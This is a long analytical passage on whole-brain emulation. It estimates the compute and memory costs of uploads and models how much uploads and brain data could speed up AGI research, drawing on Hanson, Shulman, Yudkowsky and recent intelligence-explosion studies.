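Total computing speed is no longer an obstacle to an upload of the kind djbinder describes. According to Epoch AI's record of the largest data centres, Google's site at Papillion, Nebraska, had computing power equal to 80,000 H100s in August 2024, twice the 40,000 needed in djbinder's pessimistic case. The computing power of the largest site has doubled every seven months since then. New Carlisle has the equivalent of about 700,000 H100s, enough for 35 uploads in the central case or 17 in the pessimistic one. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), updated in November, still ranks it first at about 1,037 megawatts, ahead of Colossus 2 at 946 and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, at 824.

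Running 35 uploads there would be a poor use of $35 billion. Working around the clock at five times human speed, they would do as many hours of work in a year as about 770 full-time researchers. At $200 an hour, those researchers would cost about $310 million a year, while renting as many H100s as the uploads would need would cost about $12 billion.

For uploads to match the researchers' wages, costs have to fall. At human speed, an hour of thought costs $40,000, so the cost must fall by a factor of

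40,000 ÷ 200 = 200 = 2^7.6

which is 7.6 doublings of price-performance. Epoch AI finds that the performance an average dollar buys has grown by about 49% a year since 2023, so it doubles every 1.7 years. That makes 13 years. The table starts from the end of 2026 and assumes that rents fall in line with chip prices.

| Mark | Cost must fall by | Doublings | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| The largest data centre can run one upload | Nothing | 0 | August 2024 or earlier |
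| An hour of thought costs $200, at five times human speed | 40 times | 5.3 | About 2036 |
| An hour of thought costs $200, at human speed | 200 times | 7.6 | About 2040 |
| The chips for one upload cost $1,000 | 520,000 times | 19 | About 2059 |

The first and third rows are more than 15 years apart, and Kurzweil's $1,000 mark comes nearly 20 years later still. The $1,000 mark is a poor guide to when uploads would start replacing workers, because an employer would pay far more than that for hardware that does a researcher's job.

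The later dates are uncertain. Epoch AI's range for the doubling time is 1.4 to 2.3 years, so an hour at human speed would fall to $200 between about 2037 and 2044. The trend also comes from only three years of data, in which price-performance barely changed until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to a new generation of chips. An older Epoch AI study, *Trends in GPU price-performance*, found that price-performance doubled every 2.95 years for the best chips of their time. At that pace, the wait would be more than 22 years.

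Total speed has grown much faster than price-performance because companies have also been spending more. A doubling every seven months is 3.3-fold growth a year. Cheaper chips explain a factor of about 1.5, so spending on the largest site must have grown about 2.2-fold a year. That supports Cortese's point that a determined buyer doesn't have to wait for prices to fall. But spending can't grow this fast for long, because five more years of it would turn $35 billion into about $1.8 trillion for a single site. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected that Colossus 2 would reach the equivalent of 1.4 million H100s in 2026, but in the middle of that year the leading site had half that.

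### What both measures leave out

All these dates are based on arithmetic speed, but an upload mainly needs memory. Moravec thought this would not matter, because throughout the history of computing, machines had tended to have about a megabyte of memory for each MIPS of speed. He argued that customers kept the two in balance by considering whether their next dollar would be better spent on speed or on memory. The brain seemed to have the same ratio, since one byte for each of its 100 trillion synapses would give it 100 million megabytes of memory for its 100 million MIPS.

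AI chips no longer fit that rule. One or two H100s can do 10¹⁴ operations a second on their ordinary circuits, but it would take 1,250 of them to hold Moravec's 100 million megabytes. The imbalance is growing. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) tracks Nvidia's data-centre chips from the mid-2000s to 2025. Their speed at 16-bit arithmetic, the kind most used for AI, doubled every 1.43 years, but the size and bandwidth of their main memory doubled only every 3.3 to 3.4 years. At those rates, speed grows about 127-fold in ten years and memory about eightfold.

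The number of chips an upload needs depends on how much memory each chip has, so the memory trend is the better guide to its cost. If memory per chip doubles every 3.35 years and chip prices stay the same, 7.6 doublings take about 26 years instead of 13, and the cost of running an upload falls to $200 an hour in about 2052 instead of 2040. But Del Sozzo and colleagues find that chip prices also double about every five years. Dividing one trend by the other suggests that memory per dollar doubles only about once in ten years, so 7.6 doublings would take about 76 years.

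That last figure is probably too pessimistic. Nvidia designs its chips for AI, and a company running uploads could order chips with less arithmetic capacity and more memory. It could also use cheaper, slower memory if it accepted a slower upload. But FLOP/s per dollar doubles every 1.7 years, and a forecaster who expects the cost of running uploads to fall at the same pace is likely to be wrong by a decade or more.

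Communication delays limit how a given total speed can be used. New Carlisle's chips could run 35 uploads side by side, but the delays between chips would stop them from running one upload 35 times as fast. Computers in different places are even less useful. Kurzweil counted idle machines on the internet as extra capacity, but a signal in an optical fibre travels only about 20 kilometres in 100 microseconds, the time a human-speed upload has for each step. A million home computers scattered across a continent might have enough total speed for an upload but still be unable to run it.

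Software can change the cost as much as hardware does, by reducing C. In his 2008 scenario, Hanson expected projects to cut corners in the first emulation and quickly find savings of several orders of magnitude, after which progress would get much harder. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could make an upload thousands of times more efficient without understanding how it works, just as someone could plausibly emulate a whole bird but would need to know how birds fly to streamline the copy. Hanson replied that the first emulation would probably include far more detail than it needed. The estimate of 20,000 H100s already assumes the easiest savings, such as skipping idle synapses and deleting weak ones, so reducing it by Hanson's several orders of magnitude would count those savings twice.

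AI developers have far more freedom because they can replace a model with any other that gives equally good answers. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given score on AI benchmarks has been falling by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. At that rate, a 200-fold fall takes 2 to 3.5 years. Better chips account for only a small part of the decline.

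This also affects Hanson's threshold, which he based on human wages because he left other machine intelligence out of his scenario. An employer today would compare an upload with the cheapest AI system that can do the same work, and wouldn't pay $200 an hour for an upload if that system cost $2. For such work, the price of the cheapest AI system is falling faster than the cost of an upload.

### When the choice of measure matters

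Which measure is useful depends on when neuroscientists learn how to make an upload. If they had succeeded by 2026, the first upload would have been extremely expensive, and its arrival would have depended on finding a rich enough backer, as Cortese and Miller both expected. If they succeed after the cost of running an upload has fallen below wages, the first one will be cheap, and anyone with the scan and the software will be able to run many copies. Shulman's model of uploads that improve their own software starts from that situation.

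Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation is the late 2040s. If costs keep halving every 1.7 years, an hour of an upload's thought will cost about $5 by 2048, and a backer won't need to be especially rich. If the cost follows the growth in memory per chip, with chips at today's prices, the hour will cost about $420, roughly twice a researcher's hourly wage. If memory per dollar doubles only every ten years, it will cost nearly $9,000. Cortese's scenario of a single wealthy owner is therefore possible in the 2040s only if memory stays expensive. By 2125, the median date in the survey of neuroscientists, the cost falls below $50 even on the slowest of these trends.

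Total speed is not much help in forecasting the date. The largest data centres passed djbinder's requirement by 2024, and they will exceed it by wider margins whether or not anyone learns to emulate a brain. Total speed would become informative again if an upload turned out to need far more computing than djbinder estimates. At 10²² FLOP/s, well inside the 2008 roadmap's range, an upload would need about 150 million H100s even if arithmetic were the only limit. No project could buy that many today, so the growth of the largest data centres would then be the right thing to watch.

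## How much faster uploads could make AGI research

In the break-even test, g measures how much uploads raise the pace of AGI research, so a g of 1 means that research goes twice as fast. One upload that thinks five times as fast as a person would give a g well below 4, because researchers spend part of their time waiting for results and the upload is only one researcher among thousands. A large g would take a great many uploads. In 2008, Shulman expected uploads to allow such numbers by making themselves cheaper to run.

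### One fast researcher

Amdahl's law, which limits how much extra processors speed up a program, applies to a research project too. If p is the share of the project's time that goes on thinking, and the researcher thinks k times as fast as before, the whole project goes

1/((1 − p) + p/k)

times as fast. Take a ten-month project with nine months of thinking and one month of waiting for experiments, so that p = 0.9. An upload at five times human speed does the thinking in 1.8 months and finishes in 2.8, about 3.6 times as fast as a person. At Cortese's millionfold speed, nine months of thought take 24 seconds, but the experiments still take a month, so the project goes only 10 times as fast.

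| Share of time spent thinking | Thinking 5 times as fast | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 3.6 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 4.8 | 91 | 100 |

Cortese's overestimate of the speed-up therefore matters less than it seems to. If p is 0.9, cutting the speed-up from a million times to five times reduces the overall gain by less than two-thirds. At very high speeds, the gain depends almost entirely on p, which nobody has measured for AI research.

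An experiment in AGI research usually means training or testing a model on many chips. An upload is a program that runs on similar chips. Better emulation software would make the upload think faster, but it would not shorten training runs. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) write in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that these runs can take three months or more. To an upload thinking at five times human speed, three months would feel like 15 months. Faster chips would shorten the training run, but they would also speed up the upload, so the wait would feel just as long.

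Setting aside 20,000 H100s for one upload also means cancelling the experiments those chips would have run. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and 10% for the final training of models it released.

Gwern Branwen's essay *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation* explores the case against fast thinkers, using a room from the Japanese cartoon series *Dragon Ball Z*. Two people can spend a year in the room while one day passes outside, a 365-fold speed-up. But they can't send an email or fetch a missing part, and they come out a year older. Branwen found surprisingly few uses for it. A software company could send in programmers to clear a year's backlog of bugs overnight, but it would still have to test their work in the real world.

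Branwen replies that a real upload could use the internet, whereas sceptics imagine one shut in this room. At 365 times human speed, though, a page that loads in one second would seem to take six minutes. The upload would not age, so it would have time to earn a dozen doctorates. While waiting for a result, it could switch to another project or slow itself down until the result arrived.

Switching projects lets an upload fill its time, so a laboratory with many unrelated questions would get more of them answered. But Amdahl's law still limits the speedup when each experiment depends on the result of the one before, and the last result arrives hardly any sooner.

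Branwen also uses the law to argue for uploads. Suppose specialised AI tools do their part of a job faster and faster while a person directs them. The person's share of the remaining time, p in the formula, rises towards 100%, and replacing that person with something quicker becomes more and more valuable. The argument works as long as AI can't direct the tools itself.

### Copies are worth less than speed

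Speeding up a project more than fivefold requires running copies, but research doesn't speed up in proportion to the number of researchers, as Sandberg argued in a blog post, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010). He thought that 10,000 people working for one year probably couldn't beat 1,000 people working for ten, because key insights are rare and researchers often need one result before they can continue. As evidence, he noted that the number of people in computer science had grown 20-fold since 1970, and hardware a billionfold, without an equally radical improvement in machine intelligence.

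Economists call part of this problem "stepping on toes". They model the pace of progress as proportional to R^λ, where R is the amount of research going on at once and λ is between 0 and 1. If λ is 0.7, for example, having ten times as many researchers makes progress five times as fast, and having a hundred times as many makes it 25 times as fast.

Copying might reduce the loss. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, expect AI researchers to get in one another's way less than people do, because one system can draw up a plan and then copy itself to carry it out. Uploads could do that too. But AI systems can also share databases of what they have learned, while each upload would store its new memories in its own synapses. Researchers who had copied a brain without understanding how it works would not know how to merge those memories, so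 the copies would have to tell one another what they had learned.

Copying also lets a project choose which researchers to multiply. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that the usual economic models treat quantity as a substitute for quality. They imply, implausibly in Tadepalli's view, that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. An upload project doesn't have to trade quality for quantity, since it can make a thousand copies of an excellent researcher who agrees to be scanned.

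### Uploads that improve uploads

In Shulman's 2008 post *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, uploads work on the software that runs them, and the stock of research s grows at a rate set by the hardware h and the number of uploads e that each unit of it can run:

ds/dt = h × e(s)

Shulman didn't give a formula for e. He wrote that steady doubling would need "a very specific function", and a reader asked in the comments whether someone could explain the passage in equations. The simplest choice is a power law,

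e = k × s^a

where k is now a constant and no longer the speed-up in Amdahl's law. The exponent a measures the returns to research. Each time s doubles, e doubles a times over, so if a is 2, doubling the research makes uploads four times cheaper to run. Putting this into Shulman's equation and integrating gives, for any a except 1,

s^(1−a) = s₀^(1−a) + (1 − a) × h × k × t

where s₀ is the stock of research at the start and t is the time since then. The growth rate of s at any moment is h × k × s^(a−1).

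If a is below 1, this rate falls as research accumulates, so progress continues but each doubling takes longer than the last. If a is exactly 1, the rate is constant and s grows exponentially, doubling every 0.69/(h × k) years. If a is above 1, the rate rises with s, and s becomes infinite after

1/((a − 1) × starting growth rate) years.

Suppose people have put 10,000 researcher-years into the software, and a project has enough chips to run 5,000 uploads at human speed. The total number of researcher-years would then initially grow by 50% a year.

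| Returns (a) | First doubling of s | Second | Third | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.7 years | 2.3 years | 3.3 years | Slower each time |
| 1 | 1.4 years | 1.4 years | 1.4 years | Always the same |
| 1.5 | 1.2 years | 0.8 years | 0.6 years | Infinite after 4 years |

Ten times as many chips would produce the same curve in a tenth of the time, because h appears in the solution only multiplied by t. The explosion in the bottom row would come after about five months instead of four years. The first doubling in the top row would take two months instead of 20, though each later doubling would still take longer than the one before.

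Shulman claimed more for hardware than that. In his summary, diminishing returns may use up the gains when a project has little hardware, while with a lot of hardware positive feedback causes an explosion. With a power law this can't happen, because diminishing returns are part of a, and no quantity of chips changes a. His claim is more reasonable if people do some of the research too. Adding H human researchers gives

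ds/dt = H + h × e(s)

and when h is small, the uploads contribute so little that the people set the pace. A tenfold increase in h could then turn the uploads from a minor help into most of the workforce.

Nobody expects an actual infinity. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, traces the infinity in equations like Shulman's to the assumption that each improvement starts to help at once. In practice, a project has to design each change, test it and put it to use, and Ord calls the time this loop takes the generation time. If the generation time never falls below some minimum, a project can complete only a limited number of loops by any given date, and each adds a finite amount. Growth can still be faster than exponential, but it doesn't reach infinity on any date.

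*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) uses an example from physics to show how much the length of the loop matters. In the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in 1942, each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones. The reaction doubled every two minutes because a small share of the neutrons came out after a delay. With the same multiplication but no delayed neutrons, it would have doubled every tenth of a second.

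For uploads, the delay would include checking that an altered mind still works. If engineers want to watch an edited upload for one month of its own time before they copy it, the loop takes at least six days at five times human speed. Yudkowsky worried in 2008 about slow-acting damage that might take twenty subjective years to show. Watching for that long would stretch the loop to four years.

Shulman's equation also describes a growing number of researchers, all as clever as the person scanned. Ord classes such models as describing a "labour explosion", not an intelligence explosion. This doesn't make the equation less useful for estimating g, because a larger workforce is what would speed up AGI research.

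### Hanson's objection

Hanson thought that being first to make uploads wouldn't put a developer ahead in making them cheaper, because rivals can pay for research too. Shulman's answer depended on the leader having a supply of cheap uploaded experts. In the comments that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprinted, the discussion turned to how much those experts would actually cost.

Yudkowsky argued that the leader would get its uploads "wholesale instead of retail", and that this advantage would keep growing. Hanson replied that this overlooked opportunity cost. Using an upload for research costs its owner the rent that customers would have paid for it, however little the chips cost. He added that if buying from yourself were such an advantage, firms would form large cooperatives to buy everything wholesale, but conglomerates usually do better when broken up.

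Suppose an upload costs $50 an hour to run and customers would pay $200. Yudkowsky would say an hour of its research costs the project $50, while Hanson would say it costs $200, the price a rival would pay. Hanson is right if the project has a fixed number of chips, because every hour of research is an hour it can't sell. Yudkowsky is right if the project can rent as many extra chips as it wants at the same price, because it can run one upload for research and another for the customer. A project that needs 20,000 H100s for each upload is much closer to Hanson's case.

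Shulman also answered that the project might not want to sell. Selling the technology would reveal the secret and attract competitors, so the project would do better to keep the uploads private and improve them first. Miller pointed out that a rival with good prospects could borrow the money to catch up. Shulman agreed, as long as lenders could trust the courts to enforce repayment, but he doubted that courts could do so against a project that had succeeded.

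If Hanson is right, several projects improve uploads at a similar pace, and AGI research gets cheap labour from all of them. Whether or not he is right, explosive growth in the number of uploads depends on the value of *a*, which nobody in the debate had an estimate for.

### What AI research suggests about returns

There are now estimates for AI software, which has been getting more efficient for long enough to measure. Eth and Davidson define *r* as the number of times software doubles in efficiency or ability for each doubling of all the research ever done on it. Their *r* is the same quantity as *a*.

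In a simple example, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first doubling of efficiency takes two papers. The same chips can then run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If the second doubling takes only three papers, it takes 1.5 months, and the doublings keep getting shorter. The dividing line is r = 1, where each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the last and therefore the same amount of time.

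Software progress could still be fast even if it fizzles. If the first doubling takes a month and r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the one before, yet software improves about 30-fold in the first year. If r is 3, the second doubling takes 19 days, the third takes 12, and the fourth takes under eight.

Tadepalli compares estimates from several groups. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made separate estimates for language models and computer vision, while Ege Erdil and colleagues used computer chess. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden built a fuller simulation that also includes limits to software and losses from working in parallel.

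| Source | Basis | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several areas of software | None given | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

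Most of the central estimates are above 1, but four of the six ranges include values both above and below 1. Chan and colleagues calculate that if AI did all AI research, r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9, and nothing else limited progress, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half.

Tadepalli compares two trends. The computing needed for a fixed task has fallen by a factor of about 2.5 a year, while the number of research staff at leading companies has grown about 2.4-fold a year. Dividing the natural logarithm of the first rate by that of the second gives 0.92/0.86 = 1.07.

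This attributes all the progress to growth in staff, although the companies' computing grew as well. Cunningham and colleagues propose measuring growth in research effort as an average of the growth in staff and in computing, weighted by what companies spend on each. They cite an estimate that the total stock of chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, or 1.19 in natural logarithms. If companies spent equally on staff and on computing that grew at this rate, the average would be about 1.03 and the return would fall to 0.9, so this reasonable change in measurement is enough to change the predicted outcome from an explosion to a fizzle.

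Cunningham and colleagues also ask whether the loop in today's AI research is strong enough to sustain itself. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. They roughly estimate that each extra point would have to make AI research 15% more productive for the loop to sustain itself, and that each point has made it about 9% more productive since coding agents appeared. They add that the 9% figure seems to be rising.

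In such models, uploads would already meet one of the two conditions for an explosion. Tadepalli shows that efficiency must improve fast enough and that AI must also take over tasks from people fast enough, because the tasks left to people hold back the rest. An upload of a researcher could do all of a researcher's thinking from the start, so only efficiency would matter. In Tadepalli's simulations, which draw the uncertain inputs at random, both conditions hold in 49% of cases, and the efficiency condition holds in 56%. Tadepalli warns against reading such shares as probabilities.

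But these figures all come from software that programmers are free to redesign. Upload software has to keep reproducing a particular brain, and storing its synapses requires a minimum number of chips. djbinder's requirement is 40,000 H100s in the pessimistic case and 10,000 in the optimistic one. That difference amounts to two doublings of e, which depend on deleting a large share of the synapses. Cunningham and colleagues describe the same problem in AI, where code that already runs at half its maximum efficiency can only become twice as efficient. They expect this kind of improvement to come in "growth spurts" that end when the easy improvements run out.

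There might be more room than that to shrink an upload. If one estimate is right that everything a brain has learned would fit in 12.5 gigabytes, a 3.5-petabyte upload is about 280,000 times as large as it needs to be. To find the part worth keeping, the uploads would have to work out how a brain stores what it knows. By then they would have much of what they need to design AGI, and making cheaper copies of themselves would matter less. For upload software that people made by blind replication, a is probably well below 1 after the first few savings.

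Work on AGI wouldn't set off Shulman's loop either. Improving AI software doesn't make uploads cheaper or more numerous, so the available chips still limit how much they can help. The loop would start only once the AI could do the research itself, and it would then no longer need uploads.

### Thinking without enough experiments

Estimates of returns leave open whether more thinking is any use when the computing for experiments stays the same. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* applies a standard formula,

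Y = (½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ), with σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

where Y is the pace of research, L the amount of thinking and K the computing available for experiments. All three start at 1. If ρ is −0.2 and K stays the same, Y can't rise above 2⁵ = 32, even with unlimited thinking. The table shows how much faster research goes for this and other values.

| Amount of thinking | σ = 1 | σ = 0.83 (ρ = −0.2) | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0 |
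|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.2 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 1 |
| 100 times | 10 | 6.0 | 2.0 | 1 |
| 1,000 times | 32 | 10 | 2.0 | 1 |
| Unlimited | No limit | 32 | 2 | 1 |

So the true value of σ could matter more than the number of uploads. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure it in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024. When wages rise relative to the price of computing, a company that can easily replace people with computing should buy more computing and hire fewer people. In their main model, thinking and computing were strong substitutes, which would let research take off without more chips. When they instead assumed that experiments must grow along with the largest models, σ was close to zero, which would make extra thinking nearly worthless without extra computing.

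The data don't show which of the two versions is right. Whitfill and Wu had only rough measures of wages and research computing, and Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. The answer depends on whether experiments on small models can predict what will work on large ones. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate from very small models and that more research might improve the method, but also that small experiments may become less informative as the largest models grow.

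Eth and Davidson suggest that K can in effect grow even if nobody buys hardware. Better algorithms have reduced the computing power needed for training and experiments in the past, so the same chips can run more of them each year. This is plausible, and fast-thinking researchers would have every reason to look for such savings. The ceiling would rise over time, but it would still limit the uploads at first.

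The formula holds K steady, which overstates the benefit of uploads, because running them takes chips away from K. Suppose a company has 2,000 researchers and the equivalent of 700,000 H100s, all used for experiments. If it gives half of the chips to uploads, it can run 17, and at five times human speed they do as much thinking as 85 people. The company then has about 4% more thinking but half as much computing for experiments. With σ at 0.83, its research slows down by 29%, so g would be negative for this company on today's hardware.

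### Late uploads and the hardware overhang

Uploads could substantially help AGI research only if each one used a much smaller share of the available chips, which would happen if uploads arrived late enough. Shulman and Sandberg (2010) made the general argument in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, presented at a philosophy conference in Munich. They were replying to forecasters who expected human-level AI within a couple of decades of hardware becoming cheap enough.

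If hardware limits AI, the first human-level program will appear as soon as somebody can afford to run it. It will use most of the largest computer in existence, leaving little room for copies, and progress after that can be only about as fast as hardware improves. If software is the limit, hardware will keep improving until someone has the right idea. By then there will be a hardware overhang, meaning far more computing power than the program needs, so its owners can run thousands of copies on the first day, or run it much faster. Sandberg concluded in his blog post that an early intelligence explosion would probably be gradual, and that a late, gradual one is hard to argue for coherently.

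Sandberg and Shulman had hoped that brain emulation might arrive gradually, because scanning and simulating looked like problems that money and hardware would solve. But Sandberg conceded that neuroscience might hold uploads back, in which case the overhang would build up for them too. That has happened so far, since a data centre large enough for one upload has existed since 2024 but nobody can yet emulate a worm.

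Sandberg's explanation for late software weakens the argument. Sandberg argued that extra researchers don't speed up serial work in proportion to their number, and if that is true, it is still true after the breakthrough. An overhang gives a project a large workforce at once, but 10,000 copies of an upload may be held up by the rarity of insights and the wait for results, just as 10,000 people would be. Running the copies faster would shorten the thinking between results, but only by a factor of about five on the hardware that djbinder describes.

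The size of the overhang would depend on which hardware trend sets the cost of an upload. Suppose that the first useful uploads arrive in 2048, close to Schons's optimistic date, and that a project spends $35 billion on chips for them, roughly the cost of the largest data centre today. In 2026 the same sum would buy enough chips for 35 uploads. The table assumes that each upload runs at five times human speed, that 10,000 people are already working on AGI, and that those people keep all their own chips for experiments.

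| Trend that sets the cost | Uploads in 2048 | g if only thinking matters | g if σ = 0.83 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing speed per dollar, doubling every 1.7 years | 275,000 | 138 | 5.6 |
| Memory per chip, doubling every 3.35 years | 3,300 | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| Memory per dollar, doubling every ten years | 160 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

If σ is close to zero, g is close to zero in every row. The top row is too optimistic, because an upload mainly needs memory, and the bottom row is probably too pessimistic, because manufacturers could design chips with more memory. For a well-funded project in the late 2040s, a g of around 0.6 seems a fair central guess, which would cut ten years of remaining work to a little over six. The true value of g could easily be ten times higher or lower.

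The assumption of 10,000 people is the least safe in the table. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems match expert researchers at today's running costs, a single leading company's chips could support the equivalent of at least millions of researchers. If AI were already doing the work of five million researchers in 2048, the 275,000 uploads in the top row would increase total thinking by about a quarter, and the 3,300 in the middle row would increase it by about 0.3 per cent.

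## How brain research could speed up AI before any upload exists

Research on uploads could bring AGI sooner even if nobody ever completes an upload. Salamon noted in 2011 that better neuroscience would also help AI that borrows from the brain. In the break-even test, such help shortens W, the time that the direct route needs. AI developers could copy the brain's methods, particularly how it learns, or use recordings of brain activity as training data. Recent gains from either have been small, and djbinder estimates in a memo that spending $100 million on emulation would bring AGI about a day sooner. That estimate is very uncertain, but only extreme assumptions would raise it to a year.

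### Copying the brain's methods

AI researchers have borrowed ideas from the brain before. The first artificial neural networks, in the 1950s, imitated nerve cells, and the convolutional networks that later transformed image recognition had a layout based on the visual system.

The way the brain learns may be the most valuable thing AI developers have left to copy from it. Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026), in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, point out that teenagers learn to drive in a dozen hours, while AI models need retraining on massive datasets to take in new information. An upload project would have to discover the rules by which synapses change. If those rules were simple enough to write as an algorithm, developers could use them in an ordinary neural network without scanning anyone's brain.

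Daniel Eth, who later wrote about AI research with Davidson, compared the alternatives in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) and listed what each would need.

| Path | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| AGI from scratch | Computer hardware and AI research |
| Brain-inspired AGI | Hardware and a grasp of the brain's general principles |
| Upload | More hardware, detailed neuroscience and nanoscale probes |

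The probes would be tiny sensors that record activity inside the cells of a living brain. Eth doubted that anyone could make an upload without them, because much of the brain's processing happens inside cells and may work differently in a dish. Someone building brain-inspired AGI could fill a gap in the neuroscience with any algorithm that does the same job, but someone making an upload has to find out what the brain does. If neuroscience advanced without the probes, it would therefore favour brain-inspired AGI. Eth thought this was the least safe of the three, since it would be nearly as messy as a brain but might lack human compassion.

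The comparison is dated because it treats brain-inspired AGI as a leading contender. Developers have since made most of their progress by building larger networks, with very little new neuroscience. Eth's point about filling gaps still applies, and it is the main reason to expect work on uploads to help AI before any upload exists.

### Brain recordings as training data

Gwern Branwen's 2018 proposal *WBE and DRL* (DRL stands for deep reinforcement learning) took up an idea from the Reddit user starspawn0. Researchers would record people's brains while showing them images, then adjust a neural network until its internal activity resembled their brain activity. The network would learn what the brains have in common, without copying any one person. Branwen conceded that these methods probably weren't the best available for any task, but thought that imitation could plausibly reach AGI long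 before emulation, which needs a complete scan and far more computing.

A common way to do this is to train a network on two goals at once:

loss = task error − α × similarity to the brain

Training reduces the loss, and α sets how much the resemblance counts. If α is zero, this is ordinary training. Once training ends, the network runs without any brain data.

In *Distilling Neural Population Geometry into Transformers and GRUs for Motor Control*, Kapitonova and Ball (2026) used this method to teach networks to move a simulated arm with two joints and six muscles. The brain data were existing recordings from the motor cortex of three macaques reaching for targets. Compared with training on the task alone, using the brain data cut the median error by 13% to 73% on the training targets and by 13% to 66% in new directions.

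Those effects are large, but the brain signals may not account for most of them. Kapitonova and Ball also trained the networks to match other signals, including the monkeys' recorded hand movements. The table gives the median squared error, in square millimetres, for one type of network (a transformer, the design behind most language models) on the training targets.

| Extra training signal | Monkey 1 | Monkey 2 |
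|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3 | 31.4 |
| Ring pattern designed by the researchers | 25.7 | 12.5 |
| Hand movements | 9.8 | 15.8 |
| Brain recordings | 12.2 | 8.6 |
| Brain recordings matched to the wrong reaches | 39.4 | 28.5 |

Across the 18 comparisons of this kind, brain recordings gave the lowest error in ten and hand movements in eight. When Kapitonova and Ball pooled the results, brain recordings were significantly better on the training targets and in the new directions. But filming a hand is much easier than putting electrodes in a monkey's brain, so the gap between those two rows is the fair measure of what the recordings add. In Monkey 1, that gap is negative.

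Experiments on people mostly use fMRI, a scan that tracks blood flow and averages over huge numbers of neurons. In *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models*, Moussa and Toneva (2025) paired ten-second audio clips with scans of several listeners, each covering about 30,000 points in the brain, and trained existing speech models on the pairs. According to Kapitonova and Ball, this helped the models with tasks that depend on the meaning of speech, and a separate 2026 experiment used fMRI to improve a model's deductive reasoning.

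### What a recording is worth

*How Much is Brain Data Worth for Machine Learning?* (Lewis, Schwab and Pitkow, 2026) describes the gains in earlier experiments as modest. Some of those gains may not be specific to brain data, because training a network to match almost any extra signal, even structured noise, can stop it from fitting its training examples too closely.

Their own contribution is a mathematical model of how many ordinary training examples a set of brain recordings can replace. If a developer has n examples and the recordings are worth another v, then

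share of examples saved = v/(n + v)

In the model, v has a ceiling, however many recordings the developer adds. Suppose the ceiling is a million examples (an invented number). A developer with a million examples then saves half the examples the task would otherwise need. With 100 million examples the saving is 1%, and with 10 billion it is 0.01%. The ceiling depends on how well the recorded activity matches the task, and halving the mismatch quadruples it. The recordings help by showing the network which features of its input it can ignore.

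In one example based on fMRI, it is best to buy no brain samples once each costs 20 times as much as an ordinary labelled example. The model is linear, unlike brains and modern AI, so its numbers are only illustrative. But it gives a good reason to doubt that brain recordings will do much for language models, which already train on trillions of words.

Mineault and colleagues would use brain recordings where ordinary data are scarce. Text shows what people concluded but seldom how they noticed that their approach was failing or when they decided to try another. Nobody has properly tested the idea, because large human brain datasets mostly cover vision and language, which AI already handles well. Mineault and colleagues propose collecting about 500 hours of recordings before deciding whether to continue. Donoso (2026), in *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, would similarly reserve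 scarce brain scans for a few valuable steps in training. Neither Donoso nor Mineault and colleagues can predict how the benefit would grow with more data, and Mineault and colleagues concede that ordinary AI research may close the gaps first.

Models that predict or decode brain activity give mixed evidence on whether more recordings would help. *iBrain* (2026) increased its data from 500 to 7,160 hours, but the share of variation its model explained on one test rose only from 88.2% to 91.4%. The paper suggests that many of the hours may repeat one another. *OmniMouse* (2026), a set of models trained on 150 billion data points from the visual cortex of mice, kept improving with more data but gained little from larger models, so researchers are still short of recordings even for this region of the mouse brain.

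### The dispute over whether emulation research is harmful

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum argues that research on uploads will help AI companies long before it produces an upload. An upload needs accurate models of many parts of the brain's workings, such as the different types of neuron and the slow chemical changes behind learning. Some are much harder to model than others, so researchers will finish the easy ones years before the rest. The post calls these halfway results partial brain emulations. One example would be a simulation of a single neuron that stays accurate for a long time.

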